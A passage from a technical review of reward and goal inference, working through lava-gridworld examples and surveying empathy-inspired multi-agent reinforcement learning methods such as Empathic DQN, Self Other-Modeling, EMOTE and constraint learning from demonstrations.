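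The original method takes a lot of computation because it has to solve a planning problem repeatedly for different rewards. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) keep the softmax rule but estimate the Q-values first and derive the rewards from them. Their method is the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels.

### A detour round some lava

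A small invented example shows what G can do. An agent wants to reach either goal A or goal B, and can cross some lava or go round it:

| Goal | Across the lava | Round the lava |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 steps | 8 steps |
| B | 10 steps | 6 steps |

The agent loses 1 point for each step. It chooses a whole route by the softmax rule with a temperature of 1. The observer initially thinks A and B are equally likely. The agent goes round.

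An observer that doesn't know that lava costs anything calculates

P(round | A) = e⁻⁸ / (e⁻⁸ + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.018

P(round | B) = e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻¹⁰) ≈ 0.982

and gives B a probability of 0.982 / (0.982 + 0.018), or 98%.

Now suppose that every agent loses 10 points for crossing lava and the observer knows this. An agent that crosses loses 14 points in total on the way to A and 20 on the way to B, so it would go around the lava with probability 0.998 if it wanted A and more than 0.999 if it wanted B. The observer gives B a probability of 50%.

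Knowing G prevents a false conclusion here but doesn't reveal the goal. Nearly all agents that mind lava go around it whichever goal they want, so an observer that ignored the lava would be 98% sure of B each time and wrong about half the time. *WoRD* (2026), a paper on inferring goals from movement, makes the general point that while a path fits several goals, an observer that settles on one is wrong, even if its guess later proves correct.

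*Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) gives a general form of this calculation. For each goal, a planning program finds the best-scoring plan that includes the observed actions and the best-scoring plan that does not. The higher the first plan scores relative to the second, the better the goal predicts the behaviour. In the example, going round scores 4 points lower than crossing for A and 4 points higher for B. With the penalty, it scores 6 points higher for A and 14 points higher for B, so both goals predict the detour almost perfectly.

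They tested the method on problems such as working out which of 20 words an agent was spelling with blocks. When the observer saw a tenth of the agent's actions, an average of six words tied for most likely. When it saw all of them, the average was close to one.

The observer does not need to know the exact size of the penalty here:

| Penalty the observer assumes | Probability of B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
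| 2 | 89% |
| 4 | 67% |
| 6 | 53% |
| 10 | 50% |

The inference depends on whether the penalty outweighs the 4 steps that an agent heading for A would save by crossing, and on the temperature. If the temperature were 4 instead of 1, the agent would choose more randomly, and the observer would assign B a probability of 73% without the penalty and 54% with it.

A neural network can learn to infer less about an agent's preferences from behaviour that a movement penalty could explain. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained one to predict agents that each preferred one of four objects. A fifth of the agents received a large penalty for every move and so usually took the nearest object. If an agent had walked a long way to an object, the network predicted that it would seek the same object again. It made this prediction less confidently if the agent had taken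 the nearest one.

### When the penalty may not be shared

If lava does not hurt the observed agent, the 98% answer is correct. An observer that *projects*, meaning it applies its own penalty to the other agent, still answers 50% and so ignores good evidence.

An observer that is unsure can average over both possibilities. If it is 80% sure that the penalty is shared, whatever the goal, then

P(round | A) = 0.8 × 0.998 + 0.2 × 0.018 ≈ 0.802

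P(round | B) = 0.8 × 1.000 + 0.2 × 0.982 ≈ 0.996

and B gets 0.996 / (0.996 + 0.802), or about 55%. Averaging the two earlier answers with weights of 80% and 20% would give 60%. The correct figure is lower because the detour is itself evidence that the agent minds lava. An agent that minds it almost always goes round, while one that doesn't goes round only half the time, so the observer becomes 89% sure that the penalty is shared.

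Suppose instead that the agent crosses the lava. Every observer now favours A, but for different reasons:

| Observer | Probability of A | Probability that the penalty is shared |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the penalty | 98.2% | 0% |
| Projects the penalty | 99.97% | 100% |
| 80% sure at first | 98.2% | 1% |

The projecting observer expected the agent to cross lava only about once in 800 times. Since it is certain of the penalty, it has to treat the crossing as a mistake, one that loses the agent 6 points on the way to A but 14 on the way to B. Its false belief about the lava therefore makes it more confident about the goal. The observer that started with some doubt finds the better explanation, that this agent does not mind lava.

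Masters and Sardina (2019) prove in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* that this is a general fault of Ramírez and Geffner's formula. If a path becomes longer by the same amount for every goal, the formula assigns a higher probability to whichever goal was already most probable. In one of their examples, an agent heads for one of three goals and then walks in a loop, which raises the probability of that goal from 96.9% to 98.4%.

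Their alternative formula lowers the observer's confidence when the behaviour looks wasteful for every goal. After the same loop, the probability falls from 98.4% to 57.5%. With their settings, the projecting observer in the lava example would give A a probability of about 93% instead of 99.97%. This is a useful safeguard, but the observer would still believe that lava hurts the agent. It can correct that belief only by considering that the penalty might not be shared.

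### The observer's own weight or the evidence

Often the observer wants to estimate a number, such as how much an agent likes green pellets. Let w be the agent's true weight for pellets, w₀ the observer's own weight, and δ = w − w₀. If the observer uses its own weight as the estimate, its squared error is δ², however long it watches.

Alternatively, the observer can ignore its own weight and rely on behaviour. Suppose each of n observations gives an independent, unbiased reading of w with variance σ². The mean of the readings, x̄, has an expected squared error of σ²/n. With δ = 1 and σ² = 4, this error is 4 after one observation, 2 after two and 1 after four. The observer's own weight is therefore the better estimate until n = 4, when the two are equally good. In general, this happens at n = σ²/δ².

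The observer cannot use this rule to decide when to switch, because it does not know δ. But it may know roughly how much agents tend to differ from it. Suppose that δ varies between agents with mean 0 and variance τ². The observer can combine both sources in a weighted average,

ŵ = k x̄ + (1 − k) w₀

where k is the weight it gives to the observations. The error of ŵ is k times the error of x̄ plus (1 − k) times the error of w₀. These errors are independent and average zero, so the expected squared error is

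k² σ²/n + (1 − k)² τ²

Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives the best weight, and substituting it back gives the smallest error:

k = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

smallest expected squared error = 1 / (1/τ² + n/σ²)

With τ² = 1 and σ² = 4, the observations get a weight of 0.2 at n = 1 and 0.5 at n = 4. The expected squared errors are:

| Observations | Own weight only | Observations only | Weighted average |
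|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

If the differences and the noise are normally distributed, the weighted average is also the posterior mean, which Ramachandran and Amir recommend when the aim is a small squared error.

The weighted average is better across the population but not for every agent. For a particular agent, it beats the observations alone only if δ² is less than 2τ² + σ²/n. An agent with δ = 3 is too unusual to meet this condition at n = 4, where the weighted average has an expected squared error of 2.5, against 1 for the observations alone. More observations reduce this extra error because k approaches 1.

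This calculation also treats the division between shared and agent-specific rewards as a matter of degree. The observer can represent Bussmann and colleagues' contrast between physical harm and food by using a small τ² for harm and a large one for food. With σ² = 4, the observer would give four observations a combined weight of 1% if τ² were 0.01 and 96% if τ² were 25.

The observer has to learn τ² from other agents, which may not resemble the next one. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a network that learned what to expect from the agents in its training population. In a simpler experiment with agents that moved at random, the network predicted new agents from that population better than agents from other populations. In experiments with people, too, projecting one's own preferences onto others sometimes improves accuracy and sometimes reduces it.

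The formula also assumes that the agent's behaviour provides information about w. If the agent never comes near a pellet, watching it for longer adds no readings, and the observer's estimate of w remains its own weight.

### When the shared part helps, does nothing or misleads

Knowing the shared part, G, helps if it applies to the agent and changes how well the candidate goals predict the behaviour. In the lava example it removed a false conclusion, and on another map it can reveal the goal. Suppose that a left and a right corridor each lead to both goals in 6 steps, and the only lava lies between the right corridor and A. The agent turns right. If the observer leaves the lava penalty out of its model, it gives each goal a probability of 50%. If it includes the penalty, it expects an agent that wants A to turn right only about once in 22,000 times, so it gives B 99.99%.

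G can help even more if it gives the agent's total reward for one action in every state, which economists usually assume. Kang shows that the agent's choices in a known environment with a known discount factor then determine all its other rewards. In the earlier two-room example, an observer that knew the agent's reward for staying in each room could rule out both of the altered rewards. But knowing that lava is harmful gives the observer much less information than this, because the agent may also have private rewards for the same actions.

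G does not change the inference if it affects all the agent's options equally. If lava lay across every route to both goals, each route's reward would fall by 10 points and the softmax probabilities would stay the same. G also adds little once the observer has seen enough of the agent's behaviour to estimate the relevant weights directly.

An observer who assumes the agent shares G will be misled if it does not. In the two corridors, an agent that does not mind lava is as likely to turn right for A as for B. After seeing it turn right, this observer would be almost certain of B with no evidence for it.

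The harm done by a smaller error in G depends on how much the error changes the predicted behaviour. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study errors in an observer's model of how rewards lead to actions, and a wrong G is one such error. They prove that even a tiny error can badly distort the inferred reward, but their proof uses an agent whose biases occur at exactly the actions the observer sees.

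They also prove a more encouraging result for agents whose choices respond smoothly to rewards, so that, for example, making chocolate more rewarding never makes someone switch to vanilla. For these agents, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the average gap between the predicted and actual choice probabilities. In the lava example, an observer that assumes the correct penalty of 10 expects an agent that wants A to go round 99.8% of the time. Assuming a penalty of 8 lowers that figure only slightly, to 98.2%, but leaving the penalty out lowers it to 1.8%.

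Even with a correct G, the observer can draw the wrong conclusion if it is wrong about how the agent makes decisions. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of an agent that takes a poor reward nearby because it does not look far enough ahead to see a better one. An observer that assumes the softmax rule concludes that the two rewards are nearly equal. In the paper's simulations, using the wrong model of the agent harmed the inference far more than differences between kinds of irrationality did.

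The observer can also be wrong about which options the agent considered. An agent that crosses lava because it has not noticed a way round may mind lava as much as the observer does. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) simulated a person who took a long route through lava because they considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot assumed that the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere, so its estimate of the person's rewards was badly wrong. In other tests, with randomly chosen sets of routes, such mistakes often did not change the robot's best route.

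## Simulations in which an agent uses its own values to model another

In the calculations above, the observer started with a known lava penalty. A simulated agent that learns from scratch has to learn such values from the rewards it receives, which are only its own. Several research groups, most of them inspired by human empathy, have therefore built agents that use their own values, rewards or policies as a template for modeling another agent.

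The methods below are ordered roughly from those that assume the two agents are identical to those that allow their goals to differ. Most of the experiments measure how considerately the observer behaves rather than whether it has worked out what the other agent wants.

### Projecting a whole value function

Empathic DQN, the 2019 algorithm by Bussmann and colleagues, assumes the most. The observer trains two neural networks. One, Q, estimates its own future reward in the usual way. The other, Q_emp, also takes the other agent into account, and the observer acts on it. After each move:

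1. The observer receives a reward r and sees the new state s′.
2. It constructs a swapped state s̃, in which it and the other agent have changed places.
3. It trains Q towards y = r + γ max Q(s′, a), where the maximum is over its possible next actions a.
4. It trains Q_emp towards β y + (1 − β) γ max Q(s̃, a).

The number β is a *selfishness weight*. At β = 1 the observer ignores the other agent, and at β = 0 it pursues only what it believes is good for the other agent. Suppose one action gives y = 10 but leaves the other agent in a position that the observer would value at 2 after discounting, while a second action makes both values 9. With β = 0.5, the actions score 6 and 9, so the observer chooses the second, giving up one point of its own to leave the other agent better off.

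The observer looks only at the other agent's situation and ignores its choices, so it could watch for years without discovering that the agent's values differ from its own.

Bussmann and colleagues tried the algorithm in two gridworlds, with five training runs for each setting. In one, a robot shares a room with a cat that moves at random. The robot earns 1 point for each step it is still working, up to 500 steps. When the two collide, whichever was above or to the right harms the other. A harmed robot stops working, and a harmed cat leaves the room.

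Selfish robots harmed the cat more often. Harming the cat removed the only danger in the room, so they survived longer. Robots with a lower β learned more slowly but eventually managed to survive without harming the cat.

The robot's reward function contains no penalty for injury. The robot avoids the cat because an injury would stop it from earning points, so the harm avoidance it projects onto the cat is a means of earning points. The projection works because swapping the two agents' states turns a cat about to be hit into a robot about to be hit, and the robot has learned that such states have a low value. But the cat moves at random and shows no preferences, so we cannot determine from this experiment whether the projection was correct.

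In the other gridworld, the robot shares nine batteries with a person who also moves at random. Each agent's first battery is worth 1 point to it, the next 0.9, and so on. A robot that takes all nine earns 5.4 points. If the robot takes five and the person takes four, they earn 4.0 and 3.4, or 7.4 in total. Robots with β = 1 took many batteries, and robots with β = 0.25 took fewer than the person did. The division was most equal at β = 0.5.

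A battery is a task reward, a type of reward that Bussmann and colleagues say an agent should project onto others only narrowly. Projecting it worked here because they gave the person and the robot the same reward scale.

They also suggest a variant that projects only negative rewards, following the "silver rule" of not doing to others what you would not want done to you. This would crudely pick out the shared part of a reward. It would stop a robot from assuming that cats enjoy wall sockets, but it would still project the robot's private dislikes. In the room with the cat, the robot would have nothing to project, because all its rewards there are positive.

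### A harder test for Empathic DQN

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, tested Empathic DQN in six small grids based on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 for each step. It can smash any vat next to it. If it walks into a vat, it stays trapped until the episode ends, so it can learn from experience that being trapped is bad. In four of the grids, one of the vats holds a person. The researchers wanted the agent to free the person and spare the other vats, but gave it no reward for doing so.

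Empathic DQN reached the goal in every grid, but it smashed vats to shorten its route. It did well at freeing the person when the vat was close to the shortest route, and poorly when a rescue required a detour. Even the successful rescues are weak evidence of empathy, because an ordinary DQN agent, which considers only its own reward, freed the person in 98.7% of episodes in one grid, where smashing the vat gave it a shorter path. In the other three grids, the ordinary agent freed the person in at most 3.5% of episodes.

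Empathic DQN fails to spare empty vats because it is designed to consider the environment only as it affects the other agent. Its failure to make detours is more informative, since it had experienced being trapped. Tong and colleagues conclude that its empathy is not strong enough.

Their own method uses a set of random reward functions instead of projecting the observer's goal onto the other agent. The observer generates these functions and learns, from its own movements, how much reward it could get from each state under each one. It then calculates how much an action would change these values from the other agent's position, compared with doing nothing, and averages the changes. Smashing an occupied vat scores well because being stuck in one is bad under almost any reward function.

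Agents trained this way freed the person in at least 99.5% of episodes in all four grids. Where there was nobody to rescue, they left 99% of the vats intact in one grid but only 67% in the other, compared with 50% for ordinary DQN.

This is a version of the earlier idea that harm avoidance may be shared even if it is only a means to an end. The shared component comes from an environment that limits everyone in the same way, so the observer need not assume that the other agent shares its tastes. However, the trapped person never moves, so the observer has no behaviour from which to infer a goal. The experiment therefore tests only whether the observer acts considerately.

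### Projecting the reward for each event

In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed and colleagues have each agent project its own rewards, rather than its values, onto others. The agent fits a reward model to its own experience, then applies it to what it sees happen to other agents. The estimates are right only if all agents earn the same reward for the same event and the observer has experienced that event. Each agent therefore stores its rewarded experiences and keeps training the model on them, so that an agent that spends all its time on unrewarded work can still predict the reward from an apple.

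The agents then use the estimates in a *social preference*, a part of their objective that depends on how well the others are doing. One kind of social preference rewards an agent when the others do well, and another penalises it for being ahead or behind. Mohamed and colleagues compared these agents with selfish ones and with agents that could see everyone's true rewards. They trained each design eight times on three games:

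| Game | The dilemma | Result with estimated rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Escape Room, five agents | Pulling a lever costs 1 point. If at least three agents pull it together, a door opens and each agent at the door earns 10. | The best designs reached the maximum of 17 points, as agents with true rewards did. Selfish agents earned nothing. |
| Clean Up, five agents | Apples grow only if someone cleans a river, which earns nothing. | Groups collected about as many apples as groups with true rewards, or more. |
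| Commons Harvest, seven agents | Apples stop growing back if agents eat a whole patch. | The best design doubled the selfish agents' total, but true rewards did better still. |

In Clean Up, the estimated rewards also led to a fairer division of apples and cleaning. In one design, every agent ate about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. This group earned about 12% less in total than the most productive group with true rewards, whose poorest agent earned nothing.

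Commons Harvest is the only one of these games in which an agent can be seriously injured. Agents can fire a beam, and the target loses 50 points, whereas an apple is worth 1. Mohamed and colleagues say that the reward model mostly learned this penalty, which they give as one reason their estimates were weakest in this game. An observer that fits one model to all its rewards may therefore learn a large shared harm but learn smaller rewards less well, and the smaller rewards are often the ones that differ between agents.

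In Clean Up, the estimated rewards had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with the true rewards, even when each agent could see only part of the map. The observer recognises that the other agent has eaten an apple and estimates the reward from what an apple is worth to the observer itself. It does not use the other agent's choices to work out what that agent was trying to get, so the high correlation does not show that it can infer motives.

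To see what happens when agents value things differently, Mohamed and colleagues made apples worth 2 points to two of the five agents in Clean Up. An observer that values apples at 1 then underestimates these agents' rewards by half. The poorest agent nevertheless did better when the group used estimated rewards:

| Social preference | Poorest agent's return, estimated rewards | Poorest agent's return, true rewards |
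|---|---|---|
| Gains when others do well | 101 | 1 |
| Balances its own and others' rewards | 121 | 16 |
| Dislikes inequality | 224 | 117 |

This does not show that false projection is harmless, because agents that knew the true rewards did not use the information either. In every group, the two agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others did. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that the test therefore cannot show whether projection would mislead an agent that did respond to such differences. The agents' rewards also differed only mildly, since all of them still valued apples. Mohamed and colleagues say that an agent cannot use a model of its own reward to model agents whose rewards come from different events, like the green and red pellets.

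For future work, they propose that an agent could use its own reward model as a prior and correct it with IRL. This would combine a template with evidence from behaviour, as the weighted average described earlier does.

### The same policy with a different goal

Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the other agent may have a different goal but would pursue any given goal just as the observer would. Their method, Self Other-Modeling, trains each agent on all the possible goals in a game. The goal is an input to the agent's policy π, so the agent can ask what it would do in the other's position if it had some other goal. It then looks for the goal z that best explains the action a that it saw, by maximising

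log π(a | s_other, z, z_self)

where s_other is the state from the other agent's position. The observer's own goal, z_self, takes the place in the policy that normally holds a guess about the other player's goal. At the start of a game, the observer gives every possible goal the same weight. After each of the other agent's moves, it typically adjusts these weights in ten small steps, each of which makes the observed move more likely under its own policy.

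Here z represents the agent-specific reward, and the policy contains everything else, including the costs that both agents avoid and how they plan.

The researchers tested the method on three games for two players:

- In the coin game, an 8 × 8 grid holds 12 coins in three colours, and each player has a secret target colour. Both players gain when either of them collects coins in a target colour, and both lose when either collects the remaining colour.
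- In the recipe game, the players need some of the same items for their secret recipes, and there are only enough for one of them to finish.
- In the door game, one player has to stand on the switch that opens the door to the other player's secret goal.

The researchers knew each player's goal from the simulator, so they could check the observer's inferences. They counted an inference as correct only if the observer found the right goal and kept to it until the end of the game. By this measure, the observer succeeded in about 60–80% of episodes. In the coin and recipe games, 80% of the successful inferences came within the first five steps.

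Inferring the other agent's goal helped the observer play better. In the recipe game, it won about 75–80% of games against each of three other designs, which won about 15–20%. One of these did not model the opponent, and the other two learned to predict its actions. An agent that knew the opponent's true goal beat the Self Other-Modeling observer by a large margin, so better inference would have improved its play further. In the door game, where the observer took longer to identify the goal, its advantage over the other designs was smaller.

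The coin game shows that an agent can predict actions without understanding goals. Agents of the two designs that learned to predict their partner's moves did so correctly about half the time, but they picked up coins in the partner's colour no more often than coins in the colour that lowered both players' scores. Self Other-Modeling agents picked up significantly more coins in the partner's colour.

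These results are direct evidence that an observer can infer another agent's goal by using itself as a template. It is less clear how much the template contributed. In the strongest comparison, the alternative design modelled the other player with a separate network instead of the agent's own policy, but it also had no explicit goal to infer. Either difference could explain why it did worse.

The players were also unusually alike, because they had learned the same games together. Raileanu and colleagues leave agents with different reward functions, and agents the observer has not met in training, to future work. None of the games involves injury. The players share only small penalties, such as those for wasted steps or useless items, and the researchers did not test whether knowing these penalties made goals easier to infer.

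### Inferring the other agent's rewards separately

*Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues, 2022) drops the assumption that both agents have identical values. Its Sympathy framework assumes only that both agents' rewards are weighted sums of the same features, such as eating a pellet or opening a door, and the weights can differ. The observer estimates the other agent's weights by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

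It first fits a Q-function, Q̂, so that the softmax rule predicts the actions it has seen. It then works backwards to a reward:

R̂(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) − γ max Q̂(s′, a′)

In other words, the reward for a step is the part of the action's value that does not come from the next state. Finally, the observer finds the feature weights that best reproduce these rewards. The result still has the shaping and scale ambiguities described earlier.

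The framework sets the scale by multiplying the inferred weights by a constant, so that their absolute values add up to the same total as the observer's. Suppose the observer's weights are 10 for a pellet and −1 for a step, and IRL infers 1 and −1.2 for the other agent. The absolute values sum to 11 and 2.2, so the observer multiplies the inferred weights by five and gets 5 and −6. This makes the two agents' rewards comparable in size but does not correct an error in the ratio between the pellet and step weights.

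The observer then learns from β R + (1 − β) R̂, a mixture of its own reward R and the rescaled estimate R̂. The selfishness weight β rises when an action would leave the other agent much better off than the observer, and falls when it would leave the other agent much worse off.

In one set of experiments, the observer plays Pacman and tries to infer the rewards of a ghost that chases it on 80% of moves and moves at random on the rest. In the smallest maze, the framework estimated the ghost's rewards as −290 for being harmed by Pacman, −257 for each step and +28 for killing Pacman. In a larger maze, the estimated penalty for a step was greater than the penalty for harm (−224 against −150). The signs for harm and killing make sense, but it seems implausible that taking a step is about as bad for the ghost as being harmed.

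The estimates also changed with the map, even when the other agent's goal did not. In two gridworlds, the agent collects pellets and only the observer can open a door. The framework gave the open door a weight of +10.8 in the grid where the agent starts behind it, but −2.3 in the grid where only one of the agent's pellets is behind it. Senadeera and colleagues explain that an open door helps the agent at once in the first grid and perhaps much later in the second. The door feature also worked slightly differently in the two grids, which may account for some of the change. But a door that matters only because of what lies behind it has value rather than reward, and the method did not reliably distinguish the two.

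Despite these errors, the observer behaved considerately. It harmed the ghost less often than a selfish Pacman did, and won more games. It also opened the door in both gridworlds. In the grid with the inflated door weight, the error probably helped by rewarding the observer directly for opening the door. Considerate behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an observer has understood what another agent wants.

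### Redrawing what the other agent sees

EMOTE brings the observer's own values back into the Sympathy framework while still allowing the agents to have different goals. Senadeera and colleagues assume that the two agents are *analogous*, meaning that each feature one agent values has a counterpart that the other values to a similar degree. In their example, someone who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice can understand a person enjoying liquorice by imagining that the liquorice is chocolate.

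The observer trains an *imagination network*, which takes the state s that the other agent sees and redraws it as a new state s̃. The observer then applies its own Q-function to s̃. The network learns by minimising

(1 − δ) × [−log π(a | s̃)] + δ × ‖s − s̃‖₁

where a is the action that the other agent took and π is the softmax of the observer's Q-values. The term on the left is small if the observer, faced with the redrawn state, would be likely to do what the other agent did. The term on the right measures how much the network has changed the state. The number δ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them.

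In their 2023 preprint, Senadeera and colleagues illustrate this with an observer that likes green pellets and an agent that likes red ones. With a red pellet to its left and a green one below it, the agent moves left, whereas the observer would have moved down. If the network swaps the colours, the observer would also move left, so the redrawn state explains the agent's action. The observer then uses its own value for a green pellet as its estimate of the agent's value for the red one.

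This comes close to splitting a reward into shared and agent-specific parts. The network leaves walls and floors unchanged because both agents treat them alike, but it changes the colour of the pellets because each agent has its own. The term on the right makes the network treat the agents as similar except where behaviour gives evidence of a difference. At δ = 1, the network would leave the state unchanged and the observer would project its own rewards onto the other agent, as in Empathic DQN. In one experiment, the researchers kept δ at 1 until the network could copy states accurately, then lowered it so that the network could learn differences.

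Senadeera and colleagues present this as a way to infer a unique reward function. It does select one, but the scale comes from assuming that the agent is analogous to the observer, not from the agent's behaviour. If the agent cared about red pellets only half as much as the observer cares about green ones, EMOTE could miss the difference.

One experiment compared EMOTE with three existing IRL methods in a game where the observer and two other agents each collect pellets of their own colour. The observer can take a short cut over the others' pellets, which uses them up. EMOTE consistently inferred that each agent liked its own pellets. Two of the other methods, SCIRL and relative entropy IRL, did not, and the third wrongly inferred a strong dislike of taking a step.

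Better inference made surprisingly little difference to behaviour. The observer used up an average of 1.90 and 1.26 of the two agents' pellets with relative entropy IRL, and 1.88 and 1.25 with a version of EMOTE that redraws the state one square at a time. A selfish observer used up 2.38 and 1.66.

Four more games tested EMOTE within the Sympathy framework. In the assistive games, the observer can press a button to open a door for the other agent, at a cost of 1 point. In the adversarial games, the other agent can harm the observer, which costs the observer 50 points and ends the game. Pressing the button reverses their roles for a while, and the observer then earns 10 points if it harms the other agent. The table also includes a hand-written rule that swaps the pellet colours and hides the button:

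| Game and measure | Selfish | Sympathy | EMOTE, by square | EMOTE, whole view | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive 1, door opened | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Assistive 2, door opened | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Adversarial 1, harm to the other agent | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Adversarial 2, harm to the other agent | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

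EMOTE did clearly better than the original framework in two of the four games and about as well in most of the other comparisons. Considerate observers sometimes won fewer games than selfish ones. In Adversarial 2, the selfish observer won 73% of games, the two versions of EMOTE won 44% and 47%, and the original framework won 31%.

In the adversarial games, the observer also inferred that another agent dislikes harm. EMOTE estimated a strong negative reward for harm in both games, similar to the observer's own, while the original framework did so in only one. The redrawn states suggest how EMOTE did this. The button has a status of 0 when the observer is in danger and 1 when the other agent is. In Adversarial 1, the network redrew a status of 1 as 0.24 on average, and a status of 0 as 0.76. It had learned from behaviour alone that the other agent acts under threat much as the observer does.

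In these comparisons, Senadeera and colleagues judge the inferred rewards by how closely they resemble the observer's own rewards for analogous events. This favours EMOTE, because its estimates come from the observer's Q-function, and it does not measure the error relative to the other agent's true rewards.

EMOTE can also mistake an intermediate step for the other agent's goal. In Assistive 2, the network sometimes redrew the button as one of the observer's pellets, although the other agent was heading for the door behind the button, where one of its own pellets lay.

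Senadeera and colleagues expect the method to struggle in two situations. If the other agent's goals are more varied than the observer's, the observer has too few values of its own to represent them. If the goals have nothing in common, for instance because one agent collects items and the other explores, the observer may not find a useful analogy. The observer also needs a separate imagination network for each agent it models and access to what that agent sees.

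### A trained agent as a prior

In all of these methods, the observer already knows which parts of its surroundings are agents. In *Artificial Empathy*, Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) try to infer that too. Their system observes the whole grid without a record of the actions taken, and tries to explain the changes as caused by an agent that resembles one it already has.

The simulations began with an agent trained on a food game in a 15 × 15 grid, where it earned 1 point for each of three food items and lost 0.01 points for each step. The observing system started with a copy of this agent's neural networks, which represented how it perceived the grid, what it expected each action to do and which states it valued. The system then adjusted the copy to predict another agent's movements, with a penalty on each weight that grew with the square of its change. This penalty is equivalent to a normal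 prior on the weights, centred on those of the trained agent.

The expert agent it watched had learned a different game, in which it earned 1 point for reaching the lower-left edge and again lost 0.01 for each step. To make the problem harder, Kuhn and colleagues added a decoy that wandered at random. They then let the observing system play the edge game using what it had learned. On average over five runs, it scored far better than a random walk after 35 episodes and approached the expert's score, so it had learned mostly from the expert and not from the decoy.

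The two games happen to fit the split, since both penalize each step but have different goals. But the experiment measures only how well the system imitates the expert. The prior applies to the networks' weights, and no particular weight represents the step penalty or the goal, so the result does not show that the system separated them. Kuhn and colleagues also compare their system only with the expert and a random walk. Without a comparison to a version that starts from untrained networks, we cannot tell how much the prior helped.

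They describe the results as early and list several limits. The grid is small and fully visible, it contains only one real agent, and they chose a prior agent similar in structure to the expert. They have not tested how performance declines as the prior agent and the expert become less alike, or how much it depends on the sizes of the penalties.

### The missing comparison

The experiments check quite different things:

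| Method | What the observer assumes is alike | What the experiments check |
|---|---|---|
| Empathic DQN | All values | Considerate behaviour |
| Tong and colleagues' method | The effects of the environment | Considerate behaviour |
| Self-Referenced Social Preferences | The reward for each event | Cooperation, and the estimated rewards for events |
| Self Other-Modeling | The policy for any given goal | Inferred goals, and success in games |
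| Sympathy framework | The features that affect reward | Considerate behaviour, with inferred rewards reported |
| EMOTE | Analogous features with similar values | Considerate behaviour, and inferred rewards against the observer's own |
| Artificial Empathy | Neural networks with similar weights | Imitation |

Only Self Other-Modeling compares an inferred goal with the true one. None of the experiments isolates a harm component and measures whether knowing it makes the other agent's goal easier to infer. EMOTE's adversarial games contain both harm and private goals, but the observer always models them together.

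A small change to the coin game would provide such a test. Researchers could add lava to the grid and record the moves of players with secret colours. One observer would know the lava penalty from its own experience, and another would have to infer it along with the colour. If both saw the same recordings, any difference in how often they identified the colour would be due to knowing the shared penalty in advance.

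## Simulations that learn shared caution when the tasks are known

In the proposed coin game with lava, the observer would know the shared penalty and have to infer the other player's goal. Several research groups have run experiments on the reverse problem, in which the observer knows each demonstrator's goal and has to infer what the demonstrators have in common. In the equation R_i = G + S_i, the observer knows S_i and looks for G, as in repeated IRL.

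Suppose an agent wants a green pellet and loses 1 point for each step. The direct route takes four steps and crosses a grey square, but the agent takes an eight-step route around it. An observer that knows the agent's goal can calculate that it gave up 4 points, so something on the direct route must carry a penalty of at least 4 points. If agents that collect red or blue pellets also give up points to avoid grey squares, the penalty is probably shared. An observer that didn't know the goals couldn't rule out that the agent wanted something on the longer route.

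### Cheaper routes that nobody took

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) is an early statement of this argument for constraints. One of its examples is a self-driving car that must avoid the scene of an accident wherever it is going. If a demonstrator completes a task as efficiently as safety allows, then every more efficient way to complete it must be unsafe. The paper's program generates many of these more efficient routes, then looks for a map on which every cell the demonstrator visited is safe and every more efficient route contains at least one unsafe cell.

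Finding a route that scores better on the task than a demonstration does not show which of its cells is unsafe, so the program also tries changing small pieces of the demonstration. If a better-scoring route differs from a safe one in only one cell, that cell must be unsafe.

In one example, the unsafe region is a U shape on a 5 × 5 grid. Each of the 25 cells could be safe or unsafe, which gives about 33.6 million possible maps. Four demonstrations eliminate nearly all of them:

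| Demonstrations | Maps left, from visited cells alone | Maps left, from cheaper routes as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The last three maps disagree about two cells. At least one is unsafe, but no shorter route for any task crosses only one of them, so more demonstrations would not resolve the disagreement. Chou and colleagues prove that this kind of evidence can identify only the outer edge of an unsafe region, to a depth of one step. If the demonstrator walks in a straight line, no shorter route exists, so an observer that knows the demonstrator is minimising distance learns nothing about the cells on either side.

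People do not choose the lowest-cost safe route exactly. When people gave demonstrations in a driving simulator, the researchers treated a route as certainly unsafe only if its cost was at least 10% lower than that of the person's own route. They assigned a lower probability of being unsafe to routes with a smaller reduction in cost. The resulting map had the largest error of any in their experiments.

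They assumed known costs because an observer learning a penalty cannot otherwise tell whether a movement avoided the penalty or served the task. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019), in *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, kept this assumption when they extended the method to robots with many joints, such as an arm that must not spill a cup of coffee wherever it carries the cup.

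### A game between a policy and a constraint

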